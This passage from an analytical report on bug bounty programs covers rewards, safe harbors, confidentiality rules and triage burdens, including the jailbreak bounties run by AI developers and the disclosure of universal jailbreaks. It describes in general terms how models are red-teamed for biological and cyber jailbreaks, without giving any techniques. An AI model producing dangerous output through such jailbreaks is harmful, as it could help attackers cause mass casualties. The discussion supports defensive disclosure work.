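Developers have adopted some of these ideas. After reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, although the paper described its limits as still unclear. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard terms that companies can use to authorise tests of AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, the terms cover AI safety and other unintended behaviour as well as security.

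Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of the others. That is encouraging, but the companies that mentioned AI had more complete policies overall. The figures also show only that a clause existed, not that it protected people who test a model's behaviour.

No developer can promise immunity from criminal prosecution. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers, but it is unclear how much this helps someone testing a model for dangerous or illegal content. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to provide clear guidelines and, where appropriate, protections of their own.

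### Time to payment

Companies are more willing to promise a quick reply than a quick payment. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies mentioning AI flaws gave a timetable for responding, compared with 31% of the others. Some companies promised an answer within 90 days and others "as soon as possible". Anthropic's old disclosure policy promised an acknowledgement within three business days but only "best efforts" to finish the investigation promptly.

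Bounty researchers in general often complain about delays. Developers reasonably need time to repeat tests, look for duplicates and work out how serious a flaw is, but they don't need to wait for a fix before paying, especially when the fix may involve retraining a model. Mozilla's 0DIN doesn't wait for a fix, but its 30-day limit for payment starts only when it reaches an agreement with the researcher, and it doesn't guarantee how long that will take.

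### What do programs publish about their decisions?

Researchers could learn a lot from examples of reports that a program accepted and rejected. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticizes OpenAI for publishing no such examples for its Safety Bug Bounty, so outsiders can't tell whether it pays fairly. The paper suggests publishing real cases with the reasons for each decision, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

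The critique's evidence is the program's six rewards and its three-month average reward of $250. Since $250 was also the minimum, every reward in those three months must have been $250.

These figures are plausible given what the program's Bugcrowd page showed earlier. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reports that a few days after the March 2026 launch, the page listed two rewarded flaws with an average payment of $500. An increase from two to six by June would be slow but believable. The recent average could have fallen to $250 only if those first two rewards had dropped out of the three-month window.

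The critique's start date of July 2025 is harder to explain. OpenAI called the program it launched in March "public," so the bounty may have begun privately the previous summer. That would also explain how it had rewarded two flaws within days of the public launch. This is a guess, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a private phase.

For comparison, OpenAI's security bounty had paid for 417 flaws by late March, according to Quinn, or about 12 a month since it opened. Its recent average payout was about $591. The safety program was much newer and had a narrower scope, so its lower total doesn't show that OpenAI treated researchers unfairly.

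The most likely explanation, according to the critique, is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. The other explanations are that too few people knew about the program, or that OpenAI was rejecting reports to save money. To tell which is right, an outsider would need to know at least how many reports the program received and why OpenAI rejected the ones it did. OpenAI could publish this information without revealing any attacks.

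### How much secrecy does safety require?

The jailbreak programs with the largest rewards have the strictest confidentiality rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers everything participants find, and that Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent.

Software researchers have traditionally kept flaws secret for a limited time, often a few months, so that the supplier can fix them before attackers learn about them. During that time, the researchers could still warn other affected companies privately. A researcher who joins one of these jailbreak programs may have to stay silent indefinitely, and it is unclear whether they can tell a government about a technique or tell a second developer that it also works on its model.

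There is a strong case for keeping some of this information secret. When someone publishes a software flaw, defenders can install a fix or turn off the program, so publication may help them more than it helps attackers. The public can't do much to protect itself with instructions for making a biological weapon. If a jailbreak reliably produces such instructions, publishing the technique before every affected developer has blocked it could contribute to mass deaths. Even after a fix, the technique might work on another company's model or give someone an idea for a new jailbreak.

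Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this argument. They would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They would also allow reports to governments and to other developers with the same problem.

This seems a better rule than silence about everything, because the danger comes mainly from the technique and the answers it produces. An attacker gains much less from learning that Anthropic confirmed a jailbreak in March, fixed it in April and paid the researcher $25,000. Even those details might reveal which developer has the weakest safeguards, but waiting until after the fix to publish them would reduce this risk. Forbidding a researcher to warn a second developer makes the public less safe, unless the first developer passes the warning on.

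The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pass such warnings to one another. Outsiders don't know how much the members use it.

In 2026 Anthropic tried a more open approach with an unpaid program for people who find cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers.

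Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities. But differences between cybersecurity and biology could also justify different rules. Security professionals routinely use published flaws to defend their systems, while few people need to know how to get pathogen instructions from a model. The cyber program shows that Anthropic can manage jailbreak reports without requiring permanent silence, but it doesn't show that full publication would be safe in biology.

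### Who should judge the reports?

OpenAI's own teams triage reports to its Safety Bug Bounty. In their jailbreak programs, OpenAI and Anthropic also judge the results themselves, against criteria that participants can't fully see. Even the staff of FAR.AI, a nonprofit led by Gleave that tests models for several developers, find that companies listen but dispute how severe a flaw is.

A developer's conflict of interest goes well beyond the cost of the reward. Confirming a universal jailbreak may undermine the developer's advertising about its safeguards and create a record that could later be used in a negligence case. A government may also shut down access to a flagship product, which would cost the developer far more than a $35,000 reward. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, an alleged jailbreak of quite limited scope led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 within days of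 its launch.

Control over publication makes the conflict worse, because researchers can't show anyone else a report that the company wrongly rejected. If the company only judged reports, or only controlled publication, outsiders would be more likely to notice unfair decisions.

However, developers also benefit from finding real flaws before attackers do, and they know their systems best and have to make the fix. Of the 13 companies Piao and colleagues found with separate prices for AI flaws, nine paid more for them than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. This is evidence against the idea that companies generally try to play AI flaws down. Researchers also have a conflict of interest, since they earn more when a program rates their findings as severe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a good argument about incentives, but they don't document a case in which a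 developer deliberately graded a report too low.

A public grading scale would make decisions easier to check. Anthropic has published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with partner companies. It rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. The four scores produce a level from 0 to 4. Reviewers can raise that level if it seems too low for the danger, but they can't lower it.

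This prevents a company from calculating a high score and then overruling it, but not from giving low scores in the first place. The draft also gives a technique zero for ease of discovery if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but if a program used the scale to set rewards, researchers could earn less because they kept quiet, as the company asked.

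An independent appeal would deal with the conflict more directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an outside expert assess disputed reports against a published standard. The company could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and it would include such cases in its public statistics. The expert could sign a confidentiality agreement, so appeals would work even for reports about biological weapons. Appeals would cost money and require secure access to the right version of the model, but a program could limit them to the most serious reports.

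### Can a shared reporting system help?

In 2025, more than 30 researchers proposed a wider system of coordinated disclosure for AI flaws. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts: a standard report form, legal and technical safe harbors, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send reports to every affected developer and track how each responded. Longpre, one of the proposal's lead authors, said that people were either emailing flaws discreetly to the developer or posting them on social media, and that neither ensured a fix.

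Longpre and colleagues later surveyed 12 reporting systems. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

On July 1, 2026, the same team released FLARE-AI, a free tool that puts part of the 2025 proposal into practice. Researchers answer six required questions and up to 24 optional ones, and the tool produces a report they can download and send to several organisations. They don't have to identify themselves, and the tool doesn't store the report. If the flaw involves sexual images of children, the tool directs the researcher to the proper authorities instead of accepting the material.

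FLARE-AI is still a demonstration. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports directly, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design, but that does not commit them to acting on the reports they receive. Security researchers have used prototypes to report real flaws, but the team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

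The tool also doesn't grade reports or pay anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third-party clearinghouse that would do both and notify every affected developer. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. But a clearinghouse can't share a finding if the researcher has signed an agreement to keep it secret, so OpenAI and Anthropic would first have to change the terms of their jailbreak programs.

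## What does an interruption do to researchers' incentives?

How an interruption affects researchers depends on how far along they are. Those who haven't started can look for other work, and those who have found a flaw but not reported it still have some choices. Those whose reports are awaiting review have already done the work and disclosed the finding.

### A researcher's choice

The expected gain from looking for a flaw, *G*, is the expected reward minus the cost of the work:

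*G* = *a·s·b* / (1 + *i*)^*T* − *h·k*

- *b* is the reward the program promises for such a flaw.
- *a* is the chance that the operator accepts the report.
- *s* is the chance that the program still pays when the reward falls due.
- *T* is the wait for payment in years, and *i* is the yearly rate at which the researcher discounts late money.
- *h* is the hours of work, and *k* is what an hour of the researcher's time is worth elsewhere.

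Until May 2026, the Internet Bug Bounty promised $1,843 for a medium-severity flaw. Suppose finding and reporting one takes 20 hours and the report has a 50% chance of acceptance. If payment for an accepted report is certain and immediate, the expected reward is about $922, or $46 an hour. A researcher whose time is worth $30 an hour comes out about $320 ahead.

If payment takes six months and the researcher discounts late money at 20% a year, the expected reward falls by about 9%. A 20% chance that the program stops paying lowers it by another 20%, and together they reduce it to $34 an hour. If the chance of payment falls below about 65%, this researcher is better off spending the time on something else, even with no delay.

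Delay also gives a program more time to lapse. If a program has a 3% chance of lapsing each month, it has an 83% chance of still paying after six months and a 69% chance after a year. The Internet Bug Bounty paid only for flaws that had been fixed and published, and it warned researchers in its rules to expect a longer wait than in a commercial bounty.

### The Internet Bug Bounty cuts rewards for waiting reports

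The fund stopped taking new claims in March 2026 and cut its rewards in May, so the cut affected researchers whose reports were already waiting.

| Severity | Old reward | New reward | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | $9,250 | $2,257 | 76% |
| High | $4,429 | $1,009 | 77% |
| Medium | $1,843 | $297 | 84% |
| Low | $597 | $68 | 89% |

Under the same assumptions, expected pay for a medium flaw fell from about $46 to about $7 an hour. If the project takes its usual 20% share out of these amounts, the researcher's expected pay fell from about $37 to about $6 an hour.

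HackerOne explained that rewards adjust automatically to sponsors' contributions, and a slide deck from the Internet Bug Bounty shows how. For each eligible flaw, a sponsor pays 1% to 10% of what its own bounty would pay for a flaw of that severity, and the reward is the sum of these payments. In one of the deck's examples, 50 sponsors contribute $500 each to a $25,000 reward for a critical flaw. With ten sponsors contributing the same amount each, the reward is $5,000.

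Under this design, nobody sets money aside when a researcher reports a flaw. HackerOne deducts each sponsor's share from that sponsor's bounty budget when it pays the claim. A sponsor that is spending too much can lower its percentage "for future bounties", but it is unclear from the deck whether the lower percentage also applies to claims already in the queue.

Low-severity rewards fell by the largest proportion. A critical flaw brought 15 times as much as a low-severity one before the cut and 33 times as much after it. If a few typical sponsors had left, all four rewards would have fallen by about the same proportion. One possible reason for the uneven cut is that the sponsors who stayed pay relatively little for minor flaws in their own programs.

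In its March notice, HackerOne promised to pay waiting claims "without disruption" but did not mention amounts. HackerOne could argue that it kept its word by reviewing and paying the claims, but a researcher who read the notice had little reason to expect only 16% of the old reward.

Earlier participants had a clearer warning. According to a 2019 copy of the rules on FireBounty, the fund's panel considered "current submission volume and available budget" when deciding which flaws to reward. The versions in force from September 2021 called the fund "crowdfunded" but no longer included that warning.

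The researchers had no bargaining power left, because the flaws they reported were already fixed and public. This makes it tempting for an operator to save money by cutting payments for queued reports, since it keeps those reports anyway. Later, however, researchers assume a lower chance of payment from that operator and perhaps from others.

GitHub handled a similar cut differently. On July 22, 2026, it announced lower rewards for its public bounty program, starting July 27. A critical flaw would earn a fixed $10,000, down from a range of $20,000 to more than $30,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). But GitHub (2026) promised the old rates for every report it received before July 27, even though its queue was growing.

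Five days' notice did little for researchers in the middle of a long investigation, and it gave them a reason to rush their reports. Still, nobody who had already filed lost money. Some researchers could also join a permanent invitation-only program that pays $7,500 for a medium-severity flaw, compared with $2,000 in the public program. To qualify, they need one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings.

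### Do higher rewards bring more reports or better ones?

Economists measure this kind of response as an elasticity, the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in rewards. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) estimated it from HackerOne's records for August 2014 to January 2020, using more than 3,800 observations, each covering one program in one month.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in such data because a company may raise its rewards when reports decline. Sridhar and Ng tried to address this with instrumental variables, which should influence reports only through the factor being studied. Their instruments were earlier values of their variables and a database of major data breaches.

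Sridhar and Ng estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the median program, so doubling the rewards would bring only 10% to 20% more valid reports. They concluded that researchers care mostly about things other than money and that companies with small budgets can still benefit from a bounty. However, they had no measure of severity, so they counted trivial and disastrous flaws equally. Ng also worked for HackerOne, which sells bounties to such companies.

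A later study could separate the number of reports from their quality. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. Its data covered more than 900 vulnerabilities from 487 researchers. The study also looked at two other Google programs whose posted rewards had not changed.

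| Vulnerabilities | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average reward paid | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| From reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

The overall elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's estimate, but the response was much stronger for exceptional reports and stronger still for flaws in the most sensitive systems, where the elasticity was 7.24. That last figure comes from very few cases, and its confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. The published numbers imply about six such flaws in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after it.

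The evidence that higher rewards increased the total number of flaws found is weak. Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 and found one for the most sensitive systems, but they could not distinguish the overall jump from chance. When they left out flaws in Google's cloud products, the overall increase disappeared, while the increases in sensitive and exceptional findings remained.

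The elasticities are also not very solid. In the two comparison programs, the average reward paid rose by 76% even though Google had not changed the posted rewards. Averages can evidently change a lot just because researchers find a different mix of flaws. The team, most of them at Google, also used private data that outsiders can't check.

The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same after the increase, but a few of them were unusually productive. Experienced researchers shifted to more valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across flaws incidentally and need only enough money to make reporting them worthwhile. A minority treat the work as a major source of income and choose where to work based on pay.

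If that is right, a cut or a lapse would mainly discourage the professionals. As a rough estimate, suppose researchers respond to a cut just as they did to Google's increase, and that equal proportional changes in rewards always have equal proportional effects. Lowering rewards to 16% of their old level, as the Internet Bug Bounty did for medium flaws, would then reduce the number of vulnerabilities reported to about 57% of its old level, and the number from exceptional reports to about 11%.

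No one has tested how an interruption affects researchers' incentives. People may react more strongly to a broken promise than to an increase in rewards, but we can't tell from the Internet Bug Bounty's records because the program had already closed to new claims.

Google later applied a similar idea to Chrome, paying less for ordinary findings and a great deal for the best. In spring 2026 it lowered the base reward for memory safety flaws, which are errors in how a program uses memory, to $500. According to SecurityWeek, Google said it wanted short reports with concrete proof because AI had made long write-ups effortless and Google's own tools could now explain bugs. TechRadar reported that Google also offered up to $250,000 for a complete attack on the browser.

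By October, Google had partly reversed its cuts. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, reported that it was quadrupling the base rates for memory safety flaws, which would bring $500 back up to $2,000. Monthly report counts from before the cut, between the cut and the increase, and after the increase would show whether researchers respond to cuts as they do to increases.

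### AI tools change the cost of the work

The people in both studies mostly worked by hand, and AI tools have since lowered *h*, the hours needed to find and report a flaw. If a skilled researcher with good tools can find and report a medium flaw in two hours instead of 20, even the reduced $297 reward gives expected pay of $74 an hour, which is more than someone working by hand earned per hour under the old reward. A cut that drives out careful manual work may therefore still leave automated searching well paid.

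A lower reward may also leave careless reports profitable. Someone who spends six minutes generating a report with a 1% chance of acceptance can expect to earn $184 an hour when the reward is $1,843, and about $30 when it is $297. The careful manual researcher earns $7 an hour at the lower reward. Both have lost 84% of their expected earnings, but only the careful researcher has much reason to stop. The Internet Bug Bounty avoided this problem by requiring a published advisory, but most programs have to judge raw reports.

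Changes in the tools can also hide the effect of ending rewards. After curl stopped paying, it received more reports of higher quality, according to daniel.haxx.se, but other projects saw the same change.

### Delay, unfair treatment and new programs

Reward studies can't show how much researchers mind waiting. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked them directly in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023). In 2019, 56 bounty researchers listed what affected their decisions, which produced 54 distinct factors. Another 159 then rated the importance of each factor, and the team interviewed 24 people.

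Researchers rated slow or missing replies the worst of 16 difficulties, with a score of 0.130. Disappointing decisions, such as a lower severity or reward than expected, were a close second at 0.120, and duplicate reports scored 0.078. When a researcher compares two difficulties, the chance of ranking the first as worse is its score divided by the sum of both scores. A researcher would therefore rank slow replies as worse than disappointing decisions 52% of the time, and as worse than duplicate reports about 63% of the time.

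The May cut combined the two worst difficulties, since people waited and then received less than they expected. But Akgul and colleagues measured complaints, not behaviour, and a researcher may complain about a program and still send it reports, particularly if it pays well. Their method also missed people who wanted to take part but never managed to.

An operator that cuts promised rewards may also discourage people who had no claim pending, because some use published reports to judge programs. Ten of the 24 interviewees did so, and one read the reports to see how staff communicated with researchers.

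Sridhar and Ng describe another problem with slow fixes, separate from impatience. Until the company fixes a flaw, other researchers can find it too, and usually only the first to report it gets paid. In the model, slow fixes therefore lower *a* for everyone still looking.

The evidence on competition between programs is mixed. In their article, Sridhar and Ng found that new programs had no statistically significant effect on the number of reports existing ones received. An earlier version, the Stanford thesis *Hacking for Good*, found that new programs took reports away from existing ones. Maillart and colleagues, whose work the article discusses, also found this effect, but companies may have started bounties because they saw existing ones doing well.

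An established program can lose its best researchers even if the total number of reports stays the same. Sridhar and Ng cite figures showing that the top 7% of researchers sent almost 40% of valid reports. A few departures from that group could do real harm while barely changing the monthly number of reports.

### What else can a researcher do?

Many people will report a flaw they have already found even if nobody pays them, because the searching is done and reporting may take only another hour or two. Eight of Akgul's 24 interviewees had motives that mattered more to them than money, and one reported flaws regardless because "I just want to make companies secure." Ending rewards therefore probably reduces searching more than it reduces the reporting of flaws people have already found. Less searching still leaves some flaws for attackers to find first.

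During an interruption, researchers can still publish their findings. A public write-up can help a researcher's career and teach others, and 18 interviewees learned from such reports. But Akgul's raters put reputation near the bottom of the benefits of bounty work, so credit is a poor substitute for pay. Publishing before a fix exists also leaves users worse off than silence would. It makes more sense to publish after the maintainers have had a reasonable time to respond.

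Researchers can sell flaws to exploit brokers, who resell them, often to people who want to use them. Brokers' offers can be orders of magnitude higher than bounties, according to Wang and colleagues, but brokers want only a narrow range of flaws. A researcher with a medium-severity bug in an open-source library may find no buyer. According to Sridhar and Ng, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, has argued that some researchers compare bounties with criminal prices. If so, flaws that expose bank accounts are more likely to go to criminals than flaws that expose social media logins, which are worth less to them.

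Paying for better tools to find flaws may be a better defence than outbidding brokers. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model, built with researchers from MIT and Harvard, which suggests that price alone does not control this market. In the model, funding these tools was a more efficient way to shrink attackers' stock of unknown flaws.

Researchers who find a flaw in open-source code can legally get paid for it more than once. According to the Internet Bug Bounty's deck, "rational finders" often contacted companies that used the faulty code, one at a time, before telling the maintainers. This delays the fix for everyone else. The fund was meant to make it worthwhile to go straight to the maintainers, so its pause restores the incentive to contact companies first.

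**Researchers may move to another target.** Skilled researchers had attractive offers in late 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the new maximum for exceptional critical findings. Google paid 747 researchers an average of about $22,900 each in 2025. But knowledge of one system doesn't always carry over to another. Wang and colleagues saw very few people move between Google's programs, probably because the software differs. Researchers who do learn a new system may not come back when the old program reopens.

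When a program is interrupted, researchers can stop looking for flaws, which is easy for most of them because they don't live on bounties. Of the 115 people in Akgul's rating survey who gave their income, 90 earned less than $30,000 a year from the work, including 33 who earned less than $1,000. Some may also keep quiet about flaws they have already found. In a survey of 1,698 leading HackerOne researchers, cited by Sridhar and Ng, nearly a quarter had held back a flaw because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. A program that stops paying should therefore keep its reporting channel open and its safe harbor in place.

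### Missing evidence on AI flaws

None of these studies measured how researchers respond to rewards for AI flaws. Sridhar and Ng's data ended in January 2020, and Akgul's respondents took part before AI developers offered bounties. Wang and colleagues stopped their main analysis at the end of 2024 because AI tools were changing the work and other companies were changing their rewards. One of their comparison programs later added AI products, so its recent figures are hard to compare with its older ones.

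HackerOne's *9th Edition Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* counts 1,121 programs that include AI or have received a valid AI report, an increase of 270%. Valid AI reports rose by 210% and the rewards for them by 339%. The average reward for a valid AI report therefore rose by about 42%, while the number of valid reports per program fell by about 16%. Many of the programs had only just added AI, so the fall doesn't show that higher rewards discourage researchers.

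Unlike the bounties in the studies, jailbreak bounties offer a small chance of a large reward. OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak, so someone who expects to spend 100 hours needs only a 9% chance of winning to match $46 an hour. Without published results, applicants can't tell whether their chance is closer to 20% or to zero.

An interruption may also hurt jailbreak researchers more. Their work can lose its value when a bounty moves to a new model, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from using it elsewhere, so a participant who lost the reward would get neither money nor credit.

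Developers could supply much of the missing evidence without revealing any attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic could share monthly counts of applicants, reports and accepted jailbreaks from before and after their reward increases. This would allow a study like Google's, although the numbers might be small. Developers could also track whether researchers returned after having a reward cut or delayed.

### A reserve for waiting reports

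An operator can't promise to keep a bounty open forever, but it can make sure that it is always able to pay for the reports it has already accepted into its queue. The amount it should set aside is

*Reserve* = *q·v·b*

where *q* is the number of waiting reports, *v* is the share it expects to be valid and *b* is the average promised reward.

Suppose a fund like the Internet Bug Bounty has 60 claims waiting. Maintainers have already confirmed the flaws, so the fund expects 80% of the claims to qualify and the rest to fail because of duplicates or missing credit. Of the valid claims, 10% are high severity, 40% medium and 50% low. At the rates before May 2026, the average promised reward for a valid claim is $1,479, so the reserve needed is 60 × 0.8 × $1,479, or about $71,000.

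Such a fund could pay that sum. HackerOne's *Rise of Internet Bug Bounty* reports that the Internet Bug Bounty had at one point paid out $64,040 in the previous 90 days. At the rates after the cut, the same 60 claims would cost about $12,200. The fund would save roughly $59,000, and researchers would earn $1,225 less per valid claim on average.

The formula gives an average, so a fund that holds exactly $71,000 will fall short about half the time. If the claims are independent and the assumed mix of severities is right, an extra $18,000 (two standard deviations) would cover the claims in roughly 97% of cases. A single unexpected critical flaw, at $9,250, would use up about half of that margin. The fund would also need $9,600 to pay for judging the claims, at two hours per claim and $80 an hour.

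The queue should include people who have reported a flaw to a project but can't claim a reward until the project fixes it. The Internet Bug Bounty had no access to those reports, but projects could send it a monthly count without details. If 40 more flaws were waiting for a fix and half of them later qualified, the fund would need about $30,000 more.

For the reserve to work, sponsors would have to pay in when a researcher reports a flaw, at that day's posted rate, rather than when the claim comes up for payment. In this example, the fund should hold about $119,000 for rewards. As its balance fell toward that figure, it would have to find another sponsor or announce a closing date while it could still pay everyone in the queue what it had promised.

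## Can a program screen out worthless reports without losing good researchers?

A rewards budget doesn't help an operator whose staff can't check all the reports they receive. Elastic, which makes search software, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026), a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to check a typical report. At 45 minutes each, checking them all would take more than 1,000 hours, about one person's full working time for those six months.

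Writing a report used to take time too, and a well-written one often reflected careful work, as *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) points out. With AI tools, searching for vulnerabilities and writing reports both take little effort, so reviewers can now infer little from a report's polish.

Ordinary bounties gave researchers no financial reason to check their findings even before these tools existed. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) showed that, in its model, a researcher who cares only about money does no checking, because checking takes time and an unchecked report earns the same reward if it turns out to be right. This did less damage when people had to work hard to find anything to submit.

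### A refundable deposit

A program could ask researchers to risk some money of their own. Suppose each report requires a deposit, *d*, which the researcher gets back only if the program accepts the report. The reward is *b*, preparing the report costs *c*, and the chance of acceptance is *p*. The researcher's expected gain is

*p·b* − (1 − *p*)·*d* − *c*

This is positive only if

*p* > (*c* + *d*) / (*b* + *d*)

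With a $500 reward and a report that costs $5 to prepare, submitting pays whenever the chance of acceptance is above 1%. A $50 deposit raises that threshold to 10%.

| Researcher | Chance of acceptance | Cost of preparing the report | Expected gain with no deposit | Expected gain with a $50 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2% | $5 | $5 | −$44 |
| Careful | 80% | $200 | $200 | $190 |
| Careful, but facing unpredictable decisions | 45% | $200 | $25 | −$2.50 |

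The deposit costs the typical careful researcher only $10 on average, but it can drive away good researchers who can't tell what the program will accept.

A reader of *Death by a thousand slops* objected that people who send bad reports in bulk would simply pay the fee, because one success in a hundred would cover their fees. With these numbers, they would lose about $50 per report at that success rate. The objection is much stronger for large rewards. If the reward is $50,000, a $50 deposit raises the threshold from 0.01% to only 0.11%, and raising it to 10% would take a deposit of about $5,550.

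Some bounties on the Cantina platform already require deposits. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* gives $100 as an example and promises refunds for valid reports and honest mistakes. Researchers lose the deposit if their report is spam, low-effort or AI-generated, or if they deliberately exaggerate its severity. A careful researcher should lose nothing, while a careless sender who loses a $100 deposit on half of their rejected reports faces the same 10% threshold as in the example above.

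The drawback is that someone must decide whether a failed report was an honest mistake. Cohen, whose company has spent a lot of engineering time on bad reports, expected arguments over this in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* and suggested a discretionary fee if they became too frequent. Cantina also has a great deal of discretion under its rule against AI-generated reports, because so many honest researchers now use AI.

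Cohen also warned that scammers could open bounties for fake projects and keep the fees. One reader suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity. That would remove an honest operator's temptation to reject reports to keep the deposits, but a scammer could ignore the rule.

Cantina's rules don't show how well the deposits work, but Laszka and colleagues studied a similar charge in theory. In a simulation with two types of researcher, one better at checking findings than the other, charging for invalid reports improved the organisation's net benefit by up to 52%. Requiring a minimum accuracy improved it by 31%, and limiting the number of reports by 13%. The charge did best because each type could do as much checking as was worthwhile for them. None of the policies helped when rewards were too low. These results depend on invented numbers. The charge was also deducted from researchers' rewards,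 so it wouldn't deter someone who never earns one, which is the main reason to collect a deposit in advance.

Requiring payment up front excludes some people who would send good reports. They may not have $100 to spare, or a payment method the platform accepts. Cantina at first took only USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, but later switched to the payment company Stripe. Someone with ten reports waiting could have $1,000 tied up, which is more than many bounty researchers earn in a year. A user who finds a flaw by accident may not bother to report it.

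Readers of Stenberg's post suggested a good compromise, charging only people who want a reward and have no record of valid reports. Anyone else could report for free. The operator would still have to read the free reports, but people hoping for easy money would have little reason to send them.

### Reputation scores and invitations

HackerOne gives researchers a score called Signal, based on the quality of their past reports, and lets programs require a minimum score. When it introduced this option in 2016, 28% of reports on the platform were spam or not applicable, and 10% of researchers had sent half of those. HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* also reports that earlier efforts, including reputation scores, had cut such reports by about half. The reduction is encouraging, but the figures are ten years old and come from the company that sells the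 service.

Programs can now set the minimum Signal score anywhere from −1.0 to 7.0, according to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*. The score covers the past 365 days. People below the minimum get three trial reports in total for all the programs they don't qualify for. If they use all three without success, they must wait 90 days for more.

Node.js set a minimum HackerOne Signal of 1.0 in early 2026. Its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that the project received over 30 reports between December 15 and January 15, more than its team could handle. This is hard to reconcile with HackerOne's finding that the project's report volume had been flat or falling, unless the surge came too late to appear in those figures.

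At first, newcomers without a score could submit reports. On February 19, Node.js stopped this and told them to contact its security team on Slack instead. It didn't explain the change, but a minimum score can't stop people who keep opening new accounts unless it also stops genuine newcomers. Node.js kept the rule after its rewards ended, so the rule now restricts access to an unpaid reporting channel.

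Node.js has not said whether the rule reduced its workload. In *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), a maintainer described receiving 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI. The newsletter doesn't name the projects, so it is only weak evidence that the problem continued at Node.js.

Other platforms restrict newcomers less. Immunefi limits them to one report a day until they earn a reward. Sherlock accepts their reports but withholds payment until they have submitted enough valid ones.

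A good reputation may also help after a report passes the initial screen. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of very similar HackerOne reports with different outcomes and found that researchers with higher reputations tended to do better. Newcomers may therefore have trouble getting a report in and then get less benefit of the doubt.

Invitation-only programs are stricter still. Researchers invited to Google's live event in Tokyo earned far more per report than participants in its AI program that is open to everyone, but the invitations may not be the only reason, since a live event also gives researchers a set time and target.

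Rules that keep researchers out may let attackers find more flaws first. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models a race between researchers and attackers to find the same severe flaws. Stricter rules discourage researchers but not attackers, who never use the platform. In the main example, a rule change reduces the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. The company spends less on triage and rewards but suffers more damage from attacks. The change benefits the company overall only if triage is expensive enough, and that threshold rises with the cost of a breach.

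The platform may not notice the harm, because the average success rate improves even as the company becomes less safe. The remaining researchers face less competition, so each succeeds more often.

The model leaves out worthless reports, so it can't show the main benefit of screening. But Oyama and colleagues offer a useful test. A screening rule has certainly helped if it saves more than the cost of one breach for every valid severe report lost. In the earlier invented example, stopping 1,200 worthless reports would save $192,000 in triage. If the rule also stopped three valid reports of severe flaws, it would pass the test only if a breach cost less than $64,000. It might still be worthwhile above that figure, because attackers won't find every flaw that researchers miss.

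### Required proof

In May 2026, GitHub announced in *Raising the bar* that it would judge reports more strictly and expect a working demonstration of real harm. It welcomes AI tools as long as researchers check the results. Two months later its queue of reports was still growing, so the stricter standard hadn't solved the problem by itself.

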